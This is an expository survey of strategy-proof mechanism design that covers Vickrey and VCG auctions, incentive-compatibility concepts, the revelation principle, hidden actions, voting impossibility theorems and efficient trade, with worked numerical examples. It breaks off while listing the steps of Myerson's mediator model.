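# Strategy-proof mechanism design with hidden preferences and hidden actions

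## What the designer knows and what is hidden

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how a designer can write rules for a group of people who know things the designer does not. A seller running an auction does not know what the object is worth to each bidder. An employer does not know how hard a job is for a particular worker or, often, how hard the worker tries. The designer has to rely on what people choose to report and do, and people make those choices with their own interests in mind.

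The field grew out of a dispute about socialism and markets. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that economic institutions exist largely to communicate knowledge scattered among many people. Leonid Hurwicz gave the idea a mathematical form in 1972, when he asked what incentive people have to communicate honestly. Myerson (2007), in his Nobel lecture *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, says the designer must give people two kinds of incentive, one to share private information honestly and one to take the right actions when nobody can watch them.

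### The basic model

Several people, called agents, face a decision, such as who gets a painting, whether to build a bridge, or which contractor repairs a roof. Each agent i has a type θᵢ, which is whatever that agent privately knows, usually how much each outcome is worth to them or how costly each action is for them. The full list of types is θ, and θ₋ᵢ is the list without i's type. A mechanism is a rule, fixed and announced in advance, that maps the agents' reports r to an outcome x(r) and a payment pᵢ(r) from each agent. A negative payment means the agent receives money.

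Most of the theory assumes quasi-linear utility, the value of the outcome minus the money paid:

Uᵢ(r; θ) = vᵢ(x(r), θ) − pᵢ(r)

Here r is what the agents report and θ is what is true. Quasi-linearity rules out wealth effects. *Moral Hazard*, a textbook chapter by Rasmusen (2005), compares a worker whose utility is the wage minus the square of effort with one whose utility is the logarithm of the wage minus the square of effort. A higher wage does not change the first worker's trade-off between money and effort, but it makes the second demand more money for the same extra effort. Under quasi-linear utility, the designer can therefore use money to correct incentives without changing how the agents value outcomes.

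Agents have private values if each agent's value depends only on their own type, so they hold all the information relevant to their own preferences (Chung and Ely 2019, *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions*). Values are interdependent if an agent's value also depends on what others know. For example, a bidder for a painting would care about a rival's expert report on whether it is genuine.

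The model also assumes that the designer keeps to the announced rule. If a seller could learn that a bidder would pay 10 and then change the price to 10, few bidders would report honestly. Agents can usually opt out, so the participation constraint requires that each expects at least as much from taking part as from staying out.

### An auction in which honesty pays

Vickrey proposed the standard example in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to Ana and 8 to Ben. If both bid their values, Ana wins, pays 8 and gains 2, while Ben gains nothing.

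Ana cannot do better by changing her bid. Any other bid above 8 still wins, and she still pays 8, because Ben's bid sets her price. If she bids below 8, Ben wins the painting and she loses her gain of 2. If she bids exactly 8, they tie, and she keeps the gain only if the tie-break favours her. Ben cannot do better either. Any other bid below 10 still loses. If he bids above 10, he wins but pays 10 for a painting worth 8 to him, a loss of 2. If he bids exactly 10, he ties with Ana and either loses the painting or wins it at the same loss of 2.

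Bidding truthfully is optimal whether or not the rivals are honest. Let v be the bidder's own value and b the highest rival bid. The bidder pays b and gains v − b by winning, and gains zero by losing. A truthful bid wins when b is below v, which is when winning is profitable, and loses when b is above v. A false bid changes the result only if b falls between that bid and v. In that case, an underbidder misses a profit and an overbidder buys at a loss.

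Bidding truthfully is at least as good as any lie here, though not always strictly better. Ben could bid 9.50 and raise Ana's price by 1.50 at no cost to himself. He has no reason to, but the payments don't discourage it. The argument also covers only people who act alone. Ana could pay Ben to bid zero, take the painting for nothing and share the saving with him, but Vickrey assumes there is no such collusion. Vickrey also saw that a dishonest seller might slip in a late bid just under the top one. He proposed having a trustworthy third party collect and certify all the bids and show the winner the second-highest bid.

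In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so bidding one's true value is no longer the best strategy. If Ana values the item at 10, bids 10 and wins, she gains nothing. She wants to bid just above Ben's bid, so she has to guess what it will be. Vickrey solved the case in which every bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere in the same range starting at zero. With N bidders, each bids the fraction (N − 1)/N of their value. If the range runs from 0 to 20 and Ben is Ana's only rival, she bids 5, he bids 4, and she wins and pays 5. Against four rivals she would bid 8.

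In that symmetrical case the two auctions bring the seller the same price on average. But when bidders' values come from different ranges, the first-price auction may give the object to someone who values it less. It makes every bidder spend effort estimating what the others will bid, which is unnecessary under the second-price rule. Vickrey also considered charging the third-highest bid, but found that bidders would then bid above their values, so they would again have to guess each other's bids.

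### Three meanings of "truth is the best policy"

A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting one's true type is at least as good as any other report, whatever the others report. For every agent i, all true types θ, every false report rᵢ and all reports r₋ᵢ by the others:

Uᵢ(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ; θ) ≥ Uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ; θ)

In a strategy-proof mechanism, an agent can do no better than report truthfully, whether the others are honest, spiteful or confused, so it needs to know nothing about them. Economists also call this property dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. The second-price auction with private values has it.

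Ex post incentive compatibility asks for less. Truth must be a best reply for every realised set of types, provided the others are truthful:

Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θ) ≥ Uᵢ(rᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θ)

Under ex post incentive compatibility, an agent who later learned everyone's type would not regret having reported honestly. Agents need no beliefs about how likely the various types are, but they do need confidence that the others report honestly. *Robust mechanism design* (2005) shows that this condition is equivalent to strategy-proofness when values are private, because other people's types then affect an agent only through their reports, and any report they could make is also a type they could truly have.

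The two conditions differ under interdependent values. *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) gives the example of a public good whose value per unit to agent i is θᵢ plus γ times the sum of the others' types, so that γ measures how much other people's information matters. The paper constructs payments that make truth-telling ex post optimal for every γ ≥ 0. But if others lie, agent i's best report is θᵢ plus γ times the total amount by which they have understated their types. With two agents and γ = ½, if the other agent has type 0.6 and reports 0.4, agent i does best to overstate by 0.1 to compensate. The incentive to correct for other people's lies disappears only when γ is zero.

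Bayesian incentive compatibility is the weakest of the three conditions. Truth must be a best reply on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others and provided they are truthful:

E[Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[Uᵢ(rᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θ) | θᵢ]

The average runs over the others' possible types, weighted by what agent i believes after learning θᵢ. One of Myerson's examples shows how much those beliefs can matter. A seller values an object at 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at 20 or 100, with each value equally likely. A mediator takes their reports separately. If the seller reports 0 and the buyer reports 100, they trade at 50. If the reports are 80 and 20, they don't trade. In the other two cases they trade with probability 5/6, at a price of 20 if the reports are 0 and 20, and at 80 if they are 80 and 100.

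A seller whose true value is 0 expects to earn ½ × (5/6) × 20 + ½ × 50, or about 33.33, by reporting honestly. By claiming a value of 80, the seller expects ½ × (5/6) × 80, the same amount, and so gains nothing by lying. But if the seller learns before reporting that the buyer has reported 100, the seller expects 50 from honesty and about 66.67 from the lie. The plan is Bayesian incentive compatible but not ex post incentive compatible, and it works only if the mediator keeps each side's report hidden from the other until both have reported.

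Bayesian design also usually assumes that everyone shares the same starting probabilities, that everyone knows this, and that the designer knows those probabilities too. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) takes up the economist Robert Wilson's 1987 complaint that the rules of a trade may be common knowledge, but one agent's estimate of another's preferences seldom is. Strategy-proofness is appealing because it doesn't require such estimates, but fewer mechanisms satisfy it.

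### Why it is enough to study honest mechanisms

A designer could choose among endless kinds of rules, such as several rounds of bidding or elaborate forms. The revelation principle narrows the search to direct mechanisms in which agents report their types and honesty is an equilibrium. The designer can use one of these to reach any result that agents reach in equilibrium under any other mechanism.

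For the proof, let sᵢ(θᵢ) be the message that agent i sends in the original equilibrium when their type is θᵢ. The designer builds a new mechanism that collects reported types, computes the messages s₁(θ₁), s₂(θ₂) and so on, and applies the original rule to them. Suppose an agent of type θᵢ could gain in the new mechanism by reporting a false type rᵢ. That agent could then have gained in the original by sending sᵢ(rᵢ) instead of sᵢ(θᵢ). But sᵢ(θᵢ) was a best choice, so no such gain exists. If the original strategies are dominant, the same argument shows that the new mechanism is strategy-proof.

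For the first-price auction with two bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 20, the construction gives a rule under which each bidder reports their value, the higher report wins, and the winner pays half of their report. Ana reports 10 and pays 5, as before, but the designer now shades her bid for her.

To halve the reports, the designer has to know how many bidders there are and how their values are distributed, whereas the seller in an ordinary first-price auction can leave that knowledge to the bidders. The revelation principle also doesn't guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium, as Bergemann and Morris stress in their 2009 paper. Even a second-price auction has other equilibria. If Ben bids 20 and Ana bids zero, Ben gets the painting for nothing, and Ana could win only by paying 20. Neither gains by changing their bid, so the painting goes to Ben even though Ana values it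 more. Myerson's version of the principle also covers actions that a mediator recommends to the agents, which requires a longer argument.

### What exactly is hidden

The two things hidden from the designer so far are the agent's value for each outcome and cost of effort. Both are settled before the agent reports, and the theory treats both as part of the agent's type. A second-price rule works for costs as well as for values. If two roofers could do a job at costs of 8 and 10, the designer can award it to the lower bidder and pay that bidder the amount of the higher bid, and each roofer does best to bid their true cost.

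An action differs from a preference because the agent has yet to choose it, and the payments affect the choice. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, named the two problems hidden information and hidden action. They are also called adverse selection and moral hazard, insurance terms that Arrow thought apt only in special cases.

Myerson uses the same project to illustrate hidden information and hidden action. The project needs capital of 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The manager has no savings to forfeit. In the hidden-information version, a good manager succeeds half the time and a bad one a quarter of the time, and only the manager knows their own type. If the designer pays only for the manager's time, neither type profits from running the project, so neither has a reason to lie, and the designer funds only the good managers.

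In the hidden-action version, every manager can succeed half the time by being diligent. A manager who slacks succeeds a quarter of the time and gets private benefits worth 30, so flat pay now guarantees slacking. A bonus w for success makes diligence worthwhile only if ½w is at least 30 + ¼w, so w must be at least 120, which costs 60 on average. The project brings in 120 on average, which leaves the investors 40 short after the capital and the bonus. Nobody will fund the project, even though it is worth more than it costs with a diligent manager.

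### When the hidden action happens

An agent can take a hidden action before reporting its type. A couple may pay a surveyor to inspect a house before they bid for it, and in Arrow's example, oil companies drill exploratory wells before bidding for a lease. The action changes the agent's type, because the agent learns something new.

The designer may also be unable to see what an agent does to carry out the decision. In Arrow's explanation of sharecropping, a landlord cannot watch how carefully a farmer works the field. A fixed rent would give the farmer the strongest reason to work, but it would also put all the risk of bad weather and low prices on someone too poor to bear it, so the two split the harvest.

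The action can also come after the decision. For example, a household may become careless with candles after buying fire insurance, when the insurer has already set the premium and the cover.

Rasmusen instead classifies problems by whether they arise before or after the contract is signed. He uses "adverse selection" for what the agent knows before signing, "moral hazard with hidden actions" for what the agent does unobserved afterwards, and "hidden knowledge" for cases where the agent learns something only after signing. The field and the fire policy both belong to the period after signing, but they pose different problems for a designer who has to decide when to pay.

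### Actions that leave a trace and actions that do not

A designer who cannot see an action may still see its result, which often makes the hidden action less of a problem. Arrow points out that if the result depended on the action alone, the designer could infer the action from it. Usually, though, the result also depends on luck. For example, collisions are easy to see and nobody measures a driver's care, but careful drivers have some collisions too, so a collision does not prove that the driver was careless.

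In the standard model, as described by Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, each action has a cost to the agent and a probability for each possible result, and the designer sets a payment for each result. In their running example, idleness costs nothing and always yields a result worth 0. Moderate effort costs 1 and yields a result worth 1 or 7 with equal chance. High effort costs 2 and yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The best contract pays 3 for the top result and nothing for the rest. On average, the agent then earns 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 from high effort, 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 from moderate effort and 0 from idleness. The model assumes that the agent settles ties in the designer's favour, so the agent chooses high effort.

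The designer can induce an action with such payments exactly when no mixture of the other actions produces the same probabilities of results at a lower cost to the agent. Dütting and colleagues credit this test to Hermalin and Katz (1991). For example, suppose you pay a house-sitter not to read your diary, and a careful reader would put it back exactly as it was. Reading and not reading then lead to the same observable results with the same probabilities, so any payment tied to those results is worth the same to the house-sitter either way. If leaving the diary shut takes any effort of will, no such payment can make it the better choice.

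## Truthful reporting when only preferences are hidden

When the designer can see everything people do but not their preferences, economists have largely solved the problem. If money can change hands, they know which decision rules can be combined with payments that make honesty everyone's best strategy, and usually what those payments must be. They have also proved that some reasonable goals cannot be achieved even in this case.

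### Truthful rules as price menus

In the second-price auction, Ben's bid of 8 leaves Ana with two options. She can have the painting for 8, or go without it and pay nothing. Her own bid determines which option she gets but cannot change either price.

With private values, every strategy-proof mechanism that uses payments works this way. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, proves that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when two conditions hold for each agent i, whatever the others report:

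- Each outcome a that agent i could bring about has a price πₐ(r₋ᵢ), which depends on the others' reports alone. Agent i pays that price whenever the mechanism chooses a.
- The mechanism chooses an outcome that maximises vᵢ(a, rᵢ) − πₐ(r₋ᵢ), agent i's reported value minus the price.

With the other agents' reports fixed, an agent cannot gain by lying if their report affects the price they pay only by changing the outcome, and the mechanism chooses the outcome they like best at those prices. If the price condition fails, two reports lead to the same outcome at different prices, and an agent whose honest report leads to the higher price will send the other. If the mechanism chooses something other than the agent's favourite outcome, the agent can send whatever report leads to the favourite. The first-price auction fails the price condition because the winner pays their own bid.

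### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

The menu describes what a truthful mechanism looks like but doesn't determine which prices to set. Suppose the designer wants the efficient outcome, the one with the highest total value, but each agent cares only about their own part of that total. The designer can pay each agent an amount equal to the value everyone else gets. The agent's own value plus this payment is the total value, so the agent also wants the efficient outcome.

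The designer can also subtract any amount hᵢ that agent i's report cannot affect. This gives the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which chooses the outcome x(r) with the highest total reported value and charges

pᵢ(r) = hᵢ(r₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x(r), rⱼ)

To see that it is strategy-proof, write out what agent i gets from reporting rᵢ when their true type is θᵢ:

vᵢ(x(r), θᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x(r), rⱼ) − hᵢ(r₋ᵢ)

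The first two terms sum to the total value of the chosen outcome, using agent i's true value and the others' reported values. If agent i reports θᵢ, the mechanism chooses the outcome that maximizes this sum. No other report can increase the sum or change hᵢ, so reporting θᵢ is optimal for agent i whether or not the others are honest.

The designer still has to choose hᵢ. If it is zero, the designer must pay the agents very large sums. Edward Clarke proposed in 1971 that hᵢ should be the highest total value the others could have had without agent i. Under this rule, called the pivot mechanism, each agent pays the loss that their presence causes the others. Without Ana, Ben would get the painting, which is worth 8 to him, so she pays 8, as in the second-price auction.

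The same rule can decide whether to build a bridge that costs 100. Suppose three citizens value it at 50, 40 and 30. The total is 120, so the government should build it. Without the first citizen, the total would be 70 and the government would not build. That citizen therefore imposes a net loss of 30 on everyone else and pays 30. By the same reasoning, the other two pay 20 and 10. Each citizen ends up 20 better off, which is the whole net value of the bridge, and the government collects only 60 of the 100 it spends.

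When agents bear costs, the rule pays them instead. In Nisan's example of buying a path through a network, each link belongs to a different owner. Suppose the cheapest route uses two links that cost their owners 2 and 3, and the cheapest route that avoids either link costs 9. The buyer pays the owner of the first link 9 − 3 = 6 and the owner of the second 9 − 2 = 7. To get truthful reports, the buyer pays a total of 13 for a route whose true cost is 5, which is more than the alternative's true cost of 9.

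A designer can also make hᵢ a fixed fee, which gives a pure-VCG mechanism. The choice doesn't affect agents' incentive to report truthfully, but the pivot version can fail when agents make hidden investments beforehand that change other agents' values.

### When no other efficient rule is truthful

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that the VCG mechanisms are the only efficient ones in which honesty is a dominant strategy. Their proof needs a very large set of possible valuations, so it left open whether a designer who could rule out strange preferences could achieve efficiency and honesty without the drawbacks of VCG.

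Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that this hope is mostly unfounded. His result requires only that the possible valuations be smoothly connected, meaning that a smooth path of possible valuations joins any two of them. Every convex set of valuations, meaning one that contains all weighted averages of its members, satisfies this condition. The set of all concave valuations is one example.

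Holmström's argument is short when the functions are differentiable. Take a smooth path of valuations and number its points from 0 to 1. Let W(m, y) be the total value of the chosen outcome if agent i reports point m when the truth is y. Any payment rule gives the agent W(m, y) + g(m) for some function g, and the mechanism is a VCG mechanism if g is constant. Efficiency requires that m = y maximise W(m, y), and honesty requires that it also maximise W(m, y) + g(m). Both expressions therefore have zero slope in m at m = y, so g does too. Since y could be any point on the path, g is constant. His full proof also covers functions that are not differentiable at some points.

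Uniqueness fails when there are gaps between the possible types. Suppose Ana's value can only be a whole number, Ben bids 8, and ties go to Ben. Ana should win if her value is 9 or more. The VCG price is 8, but a price of 8.90 also gives her no reason to lie, because no possible value lies between 8 and 9. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) shows how a designer can use such gaps to maximize revenue while preserving efficiency, with prices that depend more closely on the efficient outcome than VCG prices do.

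Holmström regarded his theorem as bad news because VCG payments need not add up to zero, and restricting the valuations usually does not give the designer any other truthful payments.

### Which decision rules have truthful payments

A designer may want something other than efficiency, such as more revenue, a fairer result, or a decision that a computer can find quickly. With the others' reports held fixed, a rule x assigns an outcome to each type of one agent. For which rules x do prices exist that make honest reporting optimal for that agent?

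There is a simple check for each pair of types. Suppose type s gets outcome a and type t gets outcome b. Type s must not want to switch, so s's extra value for a over b is at least the price difference between them. Type t must not want to switch either, so t's extra value for a over b is at most that same difference. The prices drop out, and what remains is

v(a, s) − v(b, s) ≥ v(a, t) − v(b, t)

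Economists call this condition weak monotonicity. A type that gets a must value a over b by at least as much as a type that gets b does. Every rule with prices that make truthful reporting optimal satisfies this condition, but some rules satisfy it for every pair of types and still have no such prices, as the following example with three types and three outcomes shows.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Should get |
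|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 55 | 70 | A |
| Type 2 | 0 | 60 | 85 | B |
| Type 3 | 0 | 40 | 75 | C |

Prices can keep any two of the types honest, but not all three. Neither type 1 nor type 2 gains by claiming to be the other if B costs between 55 and 60 more than A. The same is true of types 1 and 3 if C costs between 70 and 75 more than A, and of types 2 and 3 if C costs between 25 and 35 more than B. But B must cost at least 55 more than A to stop type 1 from claiming to be type 2, and C must cost at least 25 more than B to stop type 2 from claiming to be type 3. So C must cost at least 80 more than A. Type 3 values C only 75 more than A, so it will claim to be type 1.

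The trouble shows up only when the designer follows the whole chain of lies. If type 1 claims to be type 2, the value of the outcome to them rises by 55. If type 2 claims to be type 3, it rises by 25. If type 3 claims to be type 1, it falls by 75. The three changes add up to a gain of 5. Cyclic monotonicity rules this out for chains of any length. For every list of types t₁, …, tₙ, with tₙ₊₁ meaning t₁ again,

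Σₖ [v(x(tₖ₊₁), tₖ) − v(x(tₖ), tₖ)] ≤ 0

Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987 that truthful prices exist exactly when this condition holds. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 Years*, notes that one direction is easy, because the prices cancel when the honesty constraints are added up around any cycle. For the other direction, the price of each type's outcome is set to the largest total gain over all chains of lies from a fixed starting type to that type. Any chain that leads to type s can be extended by having s claim to be t, so the price of t's outcome is at least the price of s's outcome plus what s would gain from the lie, which is enough to deter it. The largest total exists because going round a cycle never adds anything. In the example it does not exist, since each trip round the three types adds another 5.

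The theorem's only assumption about preferences is quasi-linear utility. Tian and Hu (2024), in *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer*, extend the condition to preferences that need not be quasi-linear. Rochet's original paper, *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Rationalizability in a Quasilinear Context* (1987), notes a parallel with revealed preference theory, where Afriat's theorem applies a similar test to a shopper's choices.

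Checking every chain is laborious, so economists have looked for cases in which checking pairs is enough. Pairs suffice if one number describes each type and higher types always place a higher value on getting more of the good. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues proved in *Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation* that pairs also suffice for many convex sets of valuations, if the rule does not use lotteries. Michael Saks and Lan Yu extended this in 2005 to every convex set, when the number of outcomes is finite.

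The example shows why convexity helps. Suppose a fourth type is possible, whose values are a weighted average of the other three types' values, with weights of one half on type 1, three tenths on type 2 and one fifth on type 3. This type values A, B and C at 0, 53.5 and 75.5. It can't get A, because it values C over A by 75.5, while type 3 values C over A by only 75 and gets C. It can't get B, because it values B over A by only 53.5, while type 1 values B over A by 55 and gets A. It can't get C, because it values C over B by only 22, while type 2 values C over B by 25 and gets B. Once such mixed types are possible, a faulty rule fails some pairwise check.

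Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues proved a converse in *Monotonicity and Implementability*. If valuations can vary in at least two dimensions and form a set that is not convex, even after adding its boundary, then some rule passes every pairwise check but has no truthful prices. The rule may have to use lotteries, including ones that sometimes choose nothing. In two dimensions, their construction uses a triangular hole in the set of types. As the type moves around the hole and back to its starting point, the changes in the agent's gain from honesty do not sum to zero. Pairwise checks can also suffice under a looser condition than convexity with linear values. *Convex Choice* (2024) requires only that, as the type moves along any straight line, the difference in value between any two outcomes never rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

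### Voting without money

Without payments the designer loses the prices, and much less is possible. Suppose voters rank several candidates and the rule picks one. A voter whose favourite has no chance may do better to vote for a second choice, as happens in many ordinary elections. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no good rule escapes this problem. Their theorem has these premises:

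- at least three candidates, each of whom wins for some set of ballots;
- voters who may have any strict ranking of the candidates;
- a rule that uses neither money nor chance;
- honesty as a dominant strategy for every voter.

The only rules that satisfy all of these are dictatorships, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

Nisan derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. Suppose that, under a strategy-proof rule, one voter changes their ballot and the winner changes from a to b. That voter must have ranked a above b on the first ballot and b above a on the second. Otherwise, a voter whose true ranking matched one of the ballots could gain by submitting the other.

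We can now use the rule to rank all the candidates. To compare a and b, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and see which one wins. The condition on changed ballots guarantees that the winner is a or b and that the comparisons never form a cycle. It also guarantees that a ranks above b if every voter prefers a to b, and that the position of a third candidate doesn't affect how a and b compare. Arrow showed that a ranking of three or more candidates with these properties must always match the same voter's ranking.

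To find that voter, start with everyone ranking b above a, and let the voters move a above b one at a time. Let Carla be the first voter whose switch changes the group's ranking. Suppose she ranks c above d. Put a third candidate e between them on her ballot, last on the ballots of those who switched before her, and first on the ballots of those after her. The voters now split over c and e as they split over a and b right after Carla switched, so the group ranks c above e. They split over e and d as they split over b and a right before she switched, so the group ranks e above d. The group therefore ranks c above d however the other voters rank them, which makes Carla the dictator.

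Every way around the impossibility result drops one of its premises. With only two candidates, majority voting is strategy-proof. With more than two, a designer can drop the assumption that voters may have any ranking. Suppose five colleagues share a thermostat, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the ideals are 18, 19, 21, 22 and 24 degrees, a rule that picks the median sets the room to 21. The colleague who wants 24 gains nothing by reporting 30, because the median stays at 21, and reporting below 21 would move it further from 24. If the rule took the average instead, reporting 30 would raise the temperature from 20.8 to 22.

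*Strategic Requirements with Indifference* (Berga and Moreno, 2007) shows that, when preferences are single-peaked, the strategy-proof rules whose possible results leave no gaps are the min-max rules, which include the median. Rules for swapping houses and assigning school places can also be strategy-proof, because each person cares only about their own house or place, and this limits how they can rank the full assignments.

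Allowing payments avoids the impossibility result in the same way. Everyone prefers paying less to paying more for the same outcome, which rules out most rankings of outcome-payment combinations.

### Weighted versions of the highest total

Even with money, a designer who allows every possible valuation has few choices. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if there are at least three outcomes, the rule sometimes chooses each of them, and each agent may attach any value to any outcome, then a strategy-proof rule without lotteries must choose the outcome a that maximises

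cₐ + Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

The designer fixes the constants cₐ and wᵢ in advance. A council could count one neighbourhood's values twice, or give a bonus of 50 to keeping the park. It could not use a rule that helps whoever is worst off, because no set of weights produces that rule. The truthful payments are VCG payments that use the same weights. *Two Simplified Proofs for Roberts' Theorem* (2009) gives shorter proofs of the result than Roberts did.

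The assumption of unrestricted valuations is the one to question. Koch (2020), in the *Journal of Mechanism and Institution Design*, notes that it rules out free disposal, the assumption that having more of a good never makes anyone worse off. It also doesn't fit ordinary auctions, where a losing bidder does not care which rival wins.

Much more is possible when each agent has a single private value for winning and gets zero from losing. Nisan shows that payments can then make a rule truthful exactly when a higher report never turns a win into a loss. A loser pays nothing, and a winner pays the lowest report that would still have won. Rules that maximise the smallest value among the agents, or the sum of squared values, meet this condition. So do rules in which a seller sets a minimum price. If two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a minimum price of ½ raises the seller's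 average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, but the seller sometimes keeps an object that a bidder values more.

### Paying for efficient trade

The bridge cost 100, but the citizens paid only 60. VCG mechanisms often run a deficit like this. If citizens may refuse to take part, the uniqueness result means that no efficient, strategy-proof mechanism can avoid the deficit here, because a citizen with no interest in the bridge can't be charged, and that fixes every other payment at the pivot amount.

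Trade between two people raises the same problem. A seller values an object at c and a buyer values it at v. Suppose both values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody pays anything without a trade. The VCG mechanism makes them trade whenever v exceeds c, charges the buyer c and pays the seller v. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.8, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.8, and an outsider has to cover the remaining 0.5.

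Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that requiring honesty to be the best choice only on average does not solve the problem. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer with value t should trade with probability t, the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer whose value is higher by a tiny amount ε could claim to have value t and get the same deal, which would be worth ε more whenever a trade took place, or tε more on average. For buyers to stay honest, their expected gain must therefore rise with their value at a rate of t. A buyer with value 0 must not expect to lose, so a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same argument gives the seller an expected gain of at least 1/6.

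The buyer and seller must therefore gain at least 1/3 between them on average. The trades create an average gain of only 1/6, so an outsider must supply at least another 1/6. This explains why Myerson's mediator in the previous section blocked one trade in six in two of the four cases. If those trades had always gone through at the same prices, a seller with value 0 would have expected to gain 35 by reporting honestly and 40 by claiming a value of 80.

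The general theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that their ranges overlap, and that every value within each range is possible. It also assumes that trade is voluntary, that no outside money comes in, and that the object always goes to whoever values it more. Dropping any one of several premises opens a way out:

- If the buyer always values the object more than the seller does, a fixed price between the two ranges works.
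- If an outsider pays, the VCG mechanism works.
- If people must take part even when they expect to lose, payments can balance while honesty remains the best reply on average. Holmström credits Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet with showing how the Bayesian approach softens his negative result.
- If the two people start out as equal co-owners, efficient trade is possible again. Each might end up as either the buyer or the seller, so neither gains as much by shading their report in one direction.
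- If some good trades may fail, the designer can post a price of ½ and let them trade only if both agree. This is strategy-proof, needs no subsidy, and captures three quarters of the possible gain in the example above.

The loss also shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but for public goods such as the bridge, adding people makes the loss worse.

### When one person's information affects another's value

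The VCG proof relied on private values. With private values, the mechanism computes the others' values from their own reports, so agent i can change the payment only by changing the outcome. If values are interdependent, agent i's report also changes the others' computed values for a given outcome. Agent i's price for that outcome then depends on their own report, so they no longer face a fixed menu of prices. McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations*, note that the natural generalisation of VCG to this case may not even be Bayesian incentive compatible.

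An efficient auction may still be possible if each bidder's private information is a single number. Suppose Ana and Ben each have the painting appraised, and its value to each of them is their own estimate plus half of the other's. If Ana's estimate is 10 and Ben's is 8, the painting is worth 14 to her and 13 to him, so she should win. The designer can charge her 12, which is what the painting would be worth to her if her estimate were also 8. Her report cannot change that price, and honesty is a best reply as long as Ben is honest.

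Now suppose that each person's value is their own estimate plus twice the other's. With estimates of 10 and 8, the painting is worth 26 to Ana and 28 to Ben, so Ben should win. If Ana's estimate were only 7, it would be worth 23 to her and 22 to Ben, so she should win. A higher estimate therefore makes the painting worth more to Ana but causes her to lose it. Giving the painting to whoever values it most fails the pairwise check, so no payments can make honest reporting her best choice. Economists therefore usually assume that an agent's own information affects their own value at least as much as it affects anyone else's.

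Even under this assumption, the designer may be unable to achieve efficiency when private information has several dimensions. Suppose a firm will build a plant at site A or site B. It privately knows that A would bring it x more in profit and cause a neighbour y more in damage. The efficient choice is A if x is greater than y. Any mechanism offers the firm a menu of chances of getting A, each with an expected payment. Two firms with the same x rank that menu identically, whatever their y, because the neighbour's damage does not affect their own profit. Apart from rare ties, they get the same chance of A, even when x exceeds y for only one of them and an efficient rule would treat them differently. VCG would charge the firm for the damage, but the designer can learn about the damage only from the firm, which will understate it.

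Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved in 2001 that such failures are the normal case. As Koch summarises their result, an efficient rule generally can't even be Bayesian incentive compatible. The theorem applies when values are interdependent, each agent's information has more than one dimension, and agents' information is independent, so that one agent's report can't be used to check another's.

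McLean and Postlewaite drop the assumption that agents' information is independent. When agents hold related information about the same facts, the designer can compare their reports and reward an agent whose report fits the others'. They prove that these rewards can be small when each agent is informationally small, meaning that one person's information rarely changes the estimate of the facts much once everyone else has reported. Honesty is then a best reply on average, and nearly always a best reply even for someone who knows the others' types. As the population grows in their model, the total cost of the rewards falls towards zero.

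Li (2017), in *Essays on Mechanism Design*, drops the unstated premise that the designer must settle all payments before anyone has experienced the outcome. In his model, decisions repeat over time, and each agent observes how well the last decision turned out for them. The resulting mechanism is efficient and truthful, and its payments balance in every period. In the plant example, the neighbour could report the damage after the firm had built the plant, and the firm could pay for the damage then.

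## Making agents both truthful and obedient

In the mechanisms so far, the designer could carry out the decision after receiving the reports, as when an auctioneer hands over a painting or a government builds a bridge. Other decisions depend on actions that agents take afterwards and nobody else can observe. A firm may learn which of its staff are skilled but be unable to check whether they work. *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (Myerson, 1982) combines hidden types and hidden actions in one model.

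### Reports, recommendations and hidden choices

The model adds a trustworthy mediator, who could be a person or a computer program, between the designer and the agents. Events happen in this order:

1. The designer announces the mechanism.
2. Each agent privately reports a type to the mediator, which may be true or false.
3. The mechanism chooses a decision y, which the designer can enforce, and an action aᵢ for each agent. The decision covers everything the designer controls, such as who gets a job and how pay depends on results.
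4. The mediator tells each agent the decision and that agent's own recommended action, but not what the others should do.
5. Each agent takes an action unseen, which may or may not be the recommended one.

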